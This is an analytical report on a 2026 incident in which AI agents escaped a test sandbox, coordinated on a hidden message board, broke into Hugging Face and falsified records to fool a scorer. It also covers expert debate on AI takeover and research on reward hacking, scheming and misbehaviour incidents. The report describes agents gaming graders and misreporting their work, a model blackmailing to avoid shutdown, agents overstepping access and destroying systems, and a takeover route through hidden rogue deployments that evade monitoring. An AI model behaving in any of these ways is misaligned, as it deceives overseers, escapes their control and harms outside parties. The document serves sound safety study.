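In its own report, OpenAI says it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that as training went on, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate hidden software received a high score after breaking into the location where the original was stored and copying it. This plausibly explains where the habits came from and fits what researchers already knew about reward hacking, but METR did not check the explanation.

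OpenAI also describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. The evidence for that is mixed. Impossible tasks, a very persistent model and a shared message board did coincide in July. But several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and a different model took part in the July 19 intrusion.

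OpenAI makes a stronger case that it could have caught the attack. It already had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI has improved the software since the incident, so this is weaker evidence of how the early July version would have performed.

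### What a single case can establish

The July break-in makes it hard to doubt that AI agents can break into another company's systems without any person directing them to, or that hundreds of agents meant to work alone can organise themselves to do it. One case is enough to show that both are possible, whatever the agents' motives were.

A single case is much weaker evidence of how often such things happen. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined it. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, working on the same test and reading the same messages. If one exciting discovery on the board drew them all in, their behaviour is closer to one observation than to 533. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts it supplied by searching for agents that had used the board, and the rest by searching for signs of the intrusion,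 so the data cannot show how the tens of thousands of other agents dealt with their own impossible tasks.

One case also cannot separate the causes. The agents had impossible tasks, long running times, reduced safeguards and a way to contact each other, and any of these may have been essential. To find out which were, someone would have to rerun the test, changing one condition at a time. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. If that result holds up, the same model may be far more dangerous in a laboratory's tests than in a customer's hands. The experiments do not show what the July agents would have done with a larger aim than a test score. Outsiders have had no chance to find out, because OpenAI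 deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and the METR investigators were never able to question it.

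## How experts read the break-in: a step toward takeover or an ordinary safety failure

Experts have drawn very different conclusions from the July break-in. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, thinks it went more than halfway to an AI takeover. Cal Newport attributes it to a company's carelessness with a hacking tool. Timing explains part of this difference. Most of the best-known sceptical readings appeared between July 22 and the end of July, when OpenAI had published only brief statements. Cotra wrote her assessment on August 28, two days after she and her colleagues released their findings.

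### Cotra's estimate

Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacks researchers had publicly documented six months earlier, the break-in "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Jack Clark (2026) quoted the remark in *Import AI 471* while explaining why the incident worried him.

In a typical earlier reward hack, one agent edits the tests its program is supposed to pass or opens a file of answers. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview recorded after the findings came out, Cotra says such cheating used to take minutes, and the most ambitious cases in an earlier METR report took hours. In one of those cases, she says, a model accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then tried several ways of hacking into METR to restart it.

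She finds the break-in worse on four dimensions. The table's last column comes from the route to takeover she later described.

| Dimension | Earlier reward hacks | The July break-in | What Cotra's route to takeover would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One agent | About 1,200 agents on one message board | Perhaps 100 to 10,000 agents that no employee knows about |
| Cooperation | None | Shared projects, sometimes at an agent's own expense | Cooperation across successive generations of models |
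| Ambition and time horizon | Passing a test, over minutes or hours | Fooling the scorer on every task, over five days | Control of a company's AI systems, probably over months |
| Deceptiveness | Little sophisticated effort to hide evidence | Falsified records aimed at an automated scorer | Lasting concealment from staff and investigators |

Cotra also gives weight to the fact that the agents gathered resources without a specific use in mind. They worked hard to improve their internet access, for example, because it might help the group in some way. Theorists use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with quite different aims will tend to seek the same means, such as knowledge and freedom of action.

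The agents' cooperation had limits. One agent devised a scheme in which agents rigged their final submissions to reveal how the scorer worked, which could help only agents that were still running. When its own turn came to try a riskier version, it backed out because it judged that the information was not worth the risk to its score.

Cotra thinks the main mitigating factor is that the agents hardly thought about people, but she doubts that this would last. The agents set out to fool an automated judge because the ExploitGym paper describes one. She thinks that if the paper had described human reviewers, the same agents would probably have put as much work into fooling them. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reasonable guess, because the models have a detailed understanding of people, which they use every day as chatbots.

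### From a rogue deployment to hard power

Cotra's post did not at first explain how a takeover would happen. *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* quotes the original wording, in which she went straight from the "50%" remark to expecting "extremely rapid advances in capabilities over the next six months". Some readers thought she was forecasting a takeover within those six months. One of them listed seven possible mechanisms, including superhuman nanotechnology, a sudden robot coup and a threat to release a biological weapon, and objected that most would not be available so soon. On August 30 Cotra added an explanation, which is closest to the least exotic mechanism on the reader's list, in which people give AI systems everything the systems need.

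The takeover scenario begins with a rogue deployment inside an AI company. Agents gain an employee's level of access and start other agents with the monitoring switched off. The company keeps releasing new models, and the hidden agents recruit each one or tamper with its training data so that it will favour them. The newer models are better at hiding and at weakening the company's security. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its research to AI systems, until the hidden group effectively controls how the next ones are built. If governments and armed forces depend on those systems by then, the group may be able to seize hard power, the ability to coerce people by force.

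An agent that cared only about its test score, with no wish to rule anything, would still have a reason to take the first step and create a hidden colony. Each July agent had a fixed budget and could not start new agents, so the group had to find volunteers for its experiments among agents with little left to lose. A hidden colony without these limits could work on cheating full time.

There is some evidence that agents can already do parts of this. Hugging Face's technical report, which Dwarkesh Patel quotes on the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes a "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes". Deleting individual processes would not have removed it, so the company had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster of computers. This shows that agents can persist, but not that they can hide. The agents that gained administrator control inside OpenAI on July 19 were so conspicuous that the company soon shut them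 down. Cotra does not know what else their access would have let them do.

One objection is that computing power is scarce and expensive, so a company should notice if somebody is stealing it. Cotra replies that a few thousand hidden agents would be hard to pick out among all the agents employees had launched on purpose. People investigating a suspicious error would also be likely to blame ordinary sloppiness, since AI agents make so many mistakes. Her own inquiry may also have missed something, because its investigators, Platformer reported, could not rule out that the model reading the transcripts for them had lied.

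Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the first step toward takeover. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents will probably be able to set up a covert and lasting rogue deployment, unless companies dramatically improve their security. She thinks agents may already have this ability, but says she lacks the expertise and inside knowledge to be sure. She does not predict that they will use it, and she gives no date for the later steps, including takeover itself. Patel finds this route to takeover persuasive even though he thinks superintelligence is perhaps five to ten years away, so a person can share Cotra's worry without sharing the shortest timelines.

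### Whether "half way" can be measured

Cotra presents her figure as a feeling and gives no unit of distance. Time horizon is the easiest of her dimensions to measure. If the earlier METR case lasted four hours, five days is thirty times as long, and another thirtyfold increase would mean five-month projects, which might be long enough for the slow infiltration she describes. The July agents had already reached the scale she worries about but had barely started deceiving people. The total could be more or less than half, depending on how the dimensions are weighted. An average would also be misleading, because a group that cannot hide will probably fail however large and cooperative it is.

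Cotra's claim that the break-in covered more than half of the distance from earlier reward hacks to takeover does not fit easily with her own account of what comes next. If the claim is right, another jump of the same size should reach takeover. But she writes that another such jump could motivate agents to try very hard to maintain a rogue deployment, which is only the start of her route to takeover. The two statements are compatible if the later steps require little more from the agents and happen mostly because the company builds better models and trusts them with more. That is mainly a prediction about companies, and transcripts of agents cheating on a test cannot confirm it.

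Being half way to takeover also doesn't mean there is a 50 per cent chance of it. Suppose Cotra's route has four steps: setting up the deployment, recruiting new models, controlling the company and seizing hard power. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is 41 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the total is about 6 per cent, and the events of July are compatible with either figure.

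The estimate is more informative as a record of how much one expert's view changed. Cotra, who had worked on AI safety for eight or nine years, began the inquiry assuming that a few agents had escaped separately and gone looking for answers. She ended it thinking that both their motives and their achievements were far more serious than she had expected.

### A careless company and a bad test

Newport gave the fullest sceptical account at the end of July. He points out that a language model can only produce text, so to take a test like ExploitGym it needs a harness, a control program that prompts the model for a plan and then carries it out with hacking tools. Models often produce odd plans, and ExploitGym's creators had already reported that agents frequently used a different flaw from the one they were given. Newport argues that a company should expect trouble if it removes a model's safeguards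 and lets a harness carry out its plans unsupervised. He also cites the Financial Times, which reported that OpenAI had received a warning about a possible "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised. He concludes that the system did what its designers had built it to do, and that people outside cybersecurity have little to worry about.

The August findings strengthen the charge of carelessness, since OpenAI had seen signs of trouble as early as May. But they undermine Newport's assumption that the model wanted to steal the solutions, because METR found that the agents were mainly trying to get their cheating past the scorer. Newport also describes one harness carrying out one plan, and he calls malicious intent "a nonsensical notion" because a model's architecture is static. A model's weights do stay fixed while it runs, but the agents stored what they learned on a shared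 message board, and the July 19 agents built on messages left by earlier ones. A group of agents can therefore develop new plans and methods even if no single model changes.

Cotra's account also weakens his claim that hacking was simply the assigned task. She says the investigators found no particular evidence that the subject of the test caused the misconduct, and that the impossible tasks seem to have mattered much more. She cites a case that OpenAI described, in which an agent that lacked a tool it needed for a biology task also broke out of its containment and cheated. It is hard to explain that case by saying the agent had been told to hack. Still, one more case is not a controlled comparison, and Cotra accepts that hacking might turn out to matter.

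Scott Alexander agreed with the sceptics about many of the facts. By July 24 he had published his own list of mitigating factors in Astral Codex Ten, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had turned off safeguards and that it might have botched the test environment. He answered the argument that the AI was only doing what it was told with the paperclip comparison and, around July 29, with a distinction between instructions and training. He argued that the agents disobeyed their instructions, which required them to use the intended method, but did what training had rewarded, which he called "the whole problem".

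Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, puts more of the blame on the test. In Live Science's late-July article *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, he says that humans relaxed the usual controls, underestimated how effectively the model would find an unexpected route, and measured success by whether it achieved an objective. He compares the model to a dog told to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park down the road, the dog will go there, and nobody would say it had gone rogue. Buckley still thinks the models' ability to chain together several vulnerabilities is significant and that security professionals should take it seriously.

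Buckley was right that the test was badly designed, and it was even worse than he could have known, because so many of its tasks were probably impossible. His comparison to a dog fits the August findings less well. The July agents already had what they were after, but hundreds of them spent the next few days trying to make it look as though they had got it legitimately. The bad design explains why they would cheat, but it doesn't fully explain why they worked for days to hide how they had done it, when the real scorer never checked.

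In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers the bad-test argument with an analysis he quotes from the writer David Spies. ExploitGym's designers knew that their puzzles had unintended solutions, but instead of removing them, they added an AI judge to decide afterwards whether a solution was the intended one. Alexander thinks such a flaw is fairly harmless in a test. He worries that companies may use similarly flawed tasks in training, where a model would learn that cheating works better than honest effort. In August OpenAI reported that training had rewarded some break-ins, which supports his view. If he is right, a bad test is a symptom of a wider problem with how companies train their models.

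These explanations can all be true at once. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, a worried commentary from late July, called the episode "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure" as well as a case of misalignment.

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, drew a much stronger practical conclusion from the same early information. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press report from July 23, he called the break-in "a warning shot to not make them smarter" and said that stopping would probably require global collaboration. He had been warning of this danger for years, and the August findings hardly affect his argument because it depends little on whether the agents were after the answers or the scorer. For the same reason, the break-in can do little to persuade someone who rejects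 his view of what smarter systems would do.

### Weak defences

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, blamed poor security for the agents' access to four accounts on outside services. He told CNBC that this was not so much a breach, because "the front door was left open". The agents had used exposed credentials to get into the accounts, and used two of them for the attack, one as a relay and the other for storage. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, which relayed the remark around July 30, makes clear that he was talking about these accounts and not the whole break-in.

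Other security experts said something similar about the main attack. Kyle Ryan of the security company Pensar called it "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Hugging Face's tools had recognised signs of an attack but did not alert a human urgently enough. The agents' techniques were old, and most of their 17,600 recorded actions failed. On July 22 the security researcher Thomas Ptacek went further (quoted in Willison, 2026). He believed that an openly available 2025 model with a suitable harness could have escaped a similar sandbox and hacked most networks. He thought people were surprised only because they had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

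If Ptacek is right, the escape reveals more about OpenAI's security than about any recent leap in AI ability, which also makes it weaker evidence of takeover. But his claim may be too strong, because OpenAI said, according to Live Science, that its models got out by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which is harder than leaving an unsecured system. He was also talking about hacking skill, not the message board, the division of labour or the falsified records, which came to light later and have little to do with how good OpenAI's security was.

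Alexander had already conceded that a perfect test environment might have contained the agents, but he rejected the idea that Hugging Face's defenders had succeeded. Around July 29 he wrote that the attack had "succeeded completely" and that the agents had got everything they wanted, while the Chinese model Hugging Face used in its response had only analysed the records afterwards. The August findings went against him on one point, since METR saw no sign that the agents had found what they were looking for, and the worried side had also been guessing where facts were missing.

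Weak defences are a reason to worry about the future unless someone repairs them. Cotra's takeover scenario depends on them, because she expects AI companies to move too fast to check their systems carefully. So a sceptic who thinks a 2025 model could have broken into most networks already accepts one of her premises.

### Whether mild harm is reassuring

According to Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten, the economist Tyler Cowen argued before the end of July that the break-in had done mild harm and that people should therefore consider such incidents less dangerous.

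Alexander replied by comparing the break-in to a mild cough that is the first noticed symptom of cancer, a first bomb at Pearl Harbor that hits an empty part of a ship, and the light rain from a hurricane's outermost cloud. Each first sign shows that the danger is real, but its mildness doesn't mean the danger is small, because cancers and hurricanes get worse and an air raid has many more chances to do damage. In Alexander's view, the break-in settled that an AI system can attack outsiders on its own, and people should judge how bad such attacks could be from what they already know about hacking and the speed of AI progress.

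Cowen's inference has some force if each incident is a fair sample of those to come. If you think it equally likely that one in ten or one in two such attacks does severe damage, a mild first attack should raise your confidence in the lower rate from 50 to about 64 per cent, because a mild attack has a probability of 0.9 at the lower rate and 0.5 at the higher. But later attacks will come from more capable systems, so the first is not a fair sample of them. Alexander's comparisons also have a weakness, which is that doctors have seen enough cancers to know how they develop, but nobody has seen enough AI attacks to know how the damage grows with the attackers' abilities.

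Another reason the damage was small is that the agents were looking for information and had no use for damage. According to The Next Web, they ran every destructive cloud command in a "dry run" mode, which shows what a command would do without doing it. The mild outcome is therefore good evidence of what these agents were after, but poor evidence of what equally skilled agents with a different aim would do.

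*An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), posted on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution on July 22, was more alarmed. It called the episode "a very serious breach" and complained that the damage from OpenAI's experiment had fallen on another company. It found some reassurance in the fact that people had detected, contained and disclosed the attack. That now looks too generous, since the investigators don't know what stopped most of the agents, and OpenAI discovered its own part only through a later intrusion.

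### What still divides the experts

Some of the disagreement was about facts, and the August findings changed several minds. Joshua Gans, an economist, had been on the optimistic side and had argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. On August 30, after reading the investigators' analysis, he wrote in *It's worse* (2026) that the evidence had arrived much sooner than he had imagined. Patel had doubted that AI systems could keep up a conspiracy, because people can read their reasoning and a single informer could end it. About 1,200 agents then used a forbidden message board, and none tried to tell a human. Patel now thinks he underrated how alike the agents are. Copies of one model with nearly the same instructions tend to make the same choice, so having many of them doesn't ensure that one will object.

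The suspicion that OpenAI was advertising its models has also become less plausible. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on July 23 that the company had always told a story about how dangerous its models are, and that investors take the danger as a sign of how powerful they are. Some people online went further and called the incident a stunt. Platformer's late-July column *A big week for AI denialism* replied that OpenAI's models had attacked a partner, that the company had failed to notice for days and that law enforcement had become involved. Now that outsiders have read the transcripts, it is very hard to believe the incident was a stunt. Thickstun's point still stands, because it was about how the company tells the story.

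Other readings did not change with the evidence. On October 25 Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, wrote that the agents had not really been "cheating" or "hacking" but were "not properly restricted" and had followed a logical path to an outside server. The restrictions were indisputably poor, but the rest of his account is hard to reconcile with the transcripts, in which agents discuss how to make their cheating look like honest work.

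It is still unclear whether OpenAI gave all the models alignment training, meaning training to behave as their developers intend. Buck Shlegeris suspected in July that some had received none, and argued that in that case the break-in could not show that such training fails. Alexander called this a useful reminder but only a guess. The guess probably doesn't apply to all the agents, since about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public.

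Much of the argument since August has been about how to describe what happened. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, told the story on August 29 as the rise and fall of three secret AI civilisations, the last of which took over part of OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this account "dangerously misleading", but accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies must greatly improve their testing. Gary Marcus (2026) took up Seth's criticism the next day in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Marcus had written earlier, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, that the system was "just trying to cheat on a test" and had not developed a motive of its own, but that people should expect more incidents like it.

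Seth and Marcus have a point about "civilisation", because the word suggests lasting institutions and the message board that METR studied was in use for less than a week. But Cotra's forecast does not depend on the word, or on whether the agents had experiences or intentions in the human sense. She defends describing these systems as having goals because they learn from human writing and are then trained to pursue goals. Patel adds that comparing the agents to humans can make them seem less dangerous than they are, because a developer could train a group of AI systems to cooperate far more closely than people do.

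The remaining disagreement is about the next generation of agents. Nico Waisman, XBOW's security chief, said of the July attack that the agent "had no reason to be quiet. Nobody asked it to be." Cotra agrees, which is why she says this might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get". The agents were skilled enough to do something alarming and careless enough for people to notice, which puts them in the narrow range that Kokotajlo doubted would produce a warning. A sceptic can reasonably infer that noisy attackers are easy to catch and that companies will now watch for them, while Cotra infers that the next agents may have a reason to be quiet and will need few new skills to stay quiet.

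## What experiments and incident records add to a single case

The July break-in may have reflected a general tendency of AI models or the unusual conditions of one company's test. A general tendency could be to seek power or just to seek high scores, and only the first leads directly to takeover. Researchers can study which goals models pursue by changing one condition of an experiment and keeping the rest the same. They need records of what agents have done elsewhere, including for ordinary users, to learn how common misconduct is.

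### Blackmail in a simulated company

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in a simulated corporate environment. In one run, the model read internal emails suggesting the company would shut it down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. According to The Jerusalem Post, blackmail attempts and other insider misconduct appeared in as many as 96 per cent of the tested scenarios. They were most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals. Other developers' models behaved similarly.

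Blackmailing someone to stay switched on looks more like power-seeking than cheating on a test does. But in this carefully written scenario, the model faced being switched off and also knew a secret it could use as blackmail, so the 96 per cent rate applies to that scenario and not to Claude's ordinary work.

Anthropic later said it believed the behaviour came from training the model on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, the model may have been continuing a familiar story. That would not make the behaviour much less dangerous, because an agent with a real email account could still send the threat.

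Anthropic also says that its newer models no longer behave like this. It is unclear how reassuring this is, since a company can train a model to behave differently in one well-known scenario without changing what it does in others. In later case studies, Anthropic described agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. It also described agents going against a user's instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model.

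### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute question how researchers study AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare this research with 1970s studies of whether apes could master language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they urge AI researchers not to repeat these mistakes.

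A true anecdote can still mislead. Suppose a chimpanzee signs "water" and then "bird" when a swan passes. It may have invented a name for swans, or it may have noticed some water and then a bird. Researchers can tell only by looking at all the pairs of signs it made, including the meaningless ones. A transcript of an AI threatening an executive has the same weakness if nobody reports what the model does when it has nothing to gain from a threat.

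In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, accept much of this kind of criticism. They agree that many experiments are artificial, lack a hypothesis, and confuse what a model can do when prompted with what it tends to do. But they point out that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so experiments can understate misconduct as well as exaggerate it. They respond by collecting cases from everyday use. This avoids the artificial setups but still relies on anecdotes, because every case begins with somebody posting a striking screenshot.

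### Testing whom a model tries to please

A better-controlled experiment is another possible answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models do what people want or what they believe will score well. These normally look the same because the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards what the developer wants. The study therefore had to make models believe that the grader rewarded the opposite of what the developer wanted.

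They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a fictional world where the grader preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred its opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and calculated a gap:

gap = (rate of the behaviour when only the grader wants it) − (rate of the behaviour when only the leadership wants it)

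The gap is positive when the model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with the leadership. Other versions of the test pit the grader against users or European law.

Most of the tests concerned trivial points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is better. The documents had to describe two opposed parties because, in early trials with only one, models treated that party's preference as everyone's. The researchers also checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

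They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while the results of contests between other parties changed comparatively little. In the most worrying test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
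|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 for the later version, but only by about 2 for the earlier one. As a side effect, either set of documents made the earlier version much more honest, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. The comparison between copies is still largely valid, since both copies had read about honesty.

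This is much stronger evidence than a collection of transcripts because it has a hypothesis, a control and a check on models whose aims the researchers already knew. It also fits the July break-in, in which agents that already had the answer worked for days to satisfy a judge they had only read about. But it mainly covers coding tasks and unfinished versions of one model, so it shows what this training can do to a model but not how the models customers use behave.

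### From high scores to power

Højmark and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might try to please its grader. It may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The second kind of model corresponds to the patient AI of the treacherous turn. Their measure gives the same result for both kinds as long as someone is grading.

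Even a model whose only goal is approval could become dangerous. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in the extreme case it might try to seize the grading process to guarantee its score. Their experiment did not test this argument about future systems.

An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 gives some evidence that learning to cheat can lead a model to more serious misbehavior. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic trained a model in real coding environments like those it uses to develop Claude. The model learned to reward hack, then began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do any of these things.

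Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to reward hack. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the trained version. So training a model to cheat on particular tests seems to make its behavior depend more on graders' preferences in general.

These results make it harder to dismiss reward hacking as a nuisance for testers, but they do not show a model seeking lasting power. The spread may also be partly preventable. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which developers reduced it by changing the training instructions to bring the rewarded behaviour closer to the intended behaviour, though this did not always work.

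### Consistent aims or random failures

A group of AI systems that wanted to take over would have to pursue the same aim for a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in such a consistent way or at random. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

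Suppose an agent should order 100 chairs. If it orders 120 every time, the squared bias is 400, and the variance and incoherence are both 0. If it orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half, its average is right, so the squared bias is 0, the variance is 400 and the incoherence is 1. If it alternates between 110 and 130, the squared bias is 400 and the variance is 100, so the incoherence is 0.2.

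Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 attempts at each task from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error was random. This held even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the pattern on the hardest questions was less clear.

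The study concludes that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If that is right, a moment of misbehavior is poor evidence that an AI could carry out a plan over several months.

The study measures whether results are consistent, not whether aims are, so its findings don't apply directly to the July agents. A burglar who tries a different window every night gets inconsistent results but always wants to get into the house. The July agents likewise tried many things, mostly to get their cheating past the scorer. They also shared their work, and Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduces incoherence, so a group of agents may be more consistent than its members. The models in the study are now several generations old.

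An incident report usually cannot separate bias from variance, because it describes a single attempt. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services coding agent that tried to fix a routine bug in December 2025 by deleting and rebuilding the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent has a systematic fault (bias) if it would do the same on most attempts, but the outage was closer to an accident (variance) if it would do so once in a thousand. Only someone who can rerun the agent can find out which it was.

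### METR's 44 incidents

The most careful collection of cases from inside AI companies predates the break-in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR collected 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misconduct, which avoided one of the main objections to the blackmail experiments.

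METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 18 cases from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that supplied them anonymously. METR graded each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five incidents had elements of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

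The list is good evidence that such misconduct was happening before July and in more than one company's models, but it cannot show how common deception is. METR chose its 18 cases from more than 100 cheating solutions because they looked the most interesting, which favored cases where the agent lied as well as cheated. Anthropic's published safety reports supplied 21 of the 44 entries, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes.

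The absence of listed cases in which an agent erased evidence is also limited reassurance, because an agent that did so successfully would be unlikely to get onto the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

METR drew conclusions that the incidents alone would not support, because it also had access to the companies' best internal models and to confidential information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that internal agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they appeared far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. These conclusions concern the first step toward takeover that Cotra later described, and METR reached them before the break-in.

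### Reports from ordinary users

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looks for misconduct outside the companies. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) says the UK government's AI Security Institute funds the observatory. Its method comes from the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who searched the social network X for posts in which people shared conversations with AI systems.

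The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap AI model filtered these down to 183,420, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. A score of 5 meant the evidence was clear and an innocent explanation was less plausible. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents.

Most incidents were minor. The score was 5 in 516 cases and at least 7 in only 30, and none scored 9. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that had offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In other incidents, coding agents deleted the entire contents of someone's hard drive and a server setup that held two and a half years of student work.

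The Observatory uses "loss of control" much more broadly than most definitions do. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives the example of a personal agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. That is misconduct, but people could still stop the agent.

Some of the incidents fit Shaffer Shane and colleagues' definition of power-seeking, which is trying to acquire excessive or prohibited resources. One agent ignored repeated orders to stop, signed up for an email service with its user's address and began obtaining an access key for itself. This could be an early form of the resource-gathering that theorists predict, but the agent's task was to fetch a verification code, and an email account may have seemed useful for that. In another case, an AI recommended a design that kept it in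 charge of other systems and admitted to a "control bias" when its user challenged it. The critique by Summerfield and colleagues applies strongly to this admission, because models often accept whatever explanation a user's question suggests.

The scoring model may also have accepted irrelevant posts. If it wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in every 500, about 367 of the 895 reports that passed before duplicates were removed would be mistakes. The model's scores agreed well with those of two human experts, but the researchers compared only 52 posts, too few to rule out an error rate that low.

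### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Companies can search internal records that outsiders cannot see. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Fortune (2026) reported that the company found three incidents in which a model had reached the open internet. Anthropic found a fourth in a wider search, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

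In these cases, a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet, so it had not broken out. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. According to SecurityWeek, 15 third parties installed the package, and the model used it to get into a real security company's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, which suggests a consistent fault more than an accident.

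Anthropic identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Both behaviors help a model continue its task and can occur without any wish for power.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published another review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, this time of Claude's unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic reported that in most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude also submitted real forms (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). Some of the sites belonged to the US government, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended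 live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune reported in October that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false tip brings an AI no closer to power, but the case matters because it happened on an ordinary public website and nobody at Anthropic noticed for two months.

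### What a rising count means

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, there would have been about 111 in the last month, so increased posting on X does not explain the whole rise. The researchers say the rest could come from worse behaviour, wider use of agents or people posting better evidence.

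Any count of known incidents is the product of four numbers:

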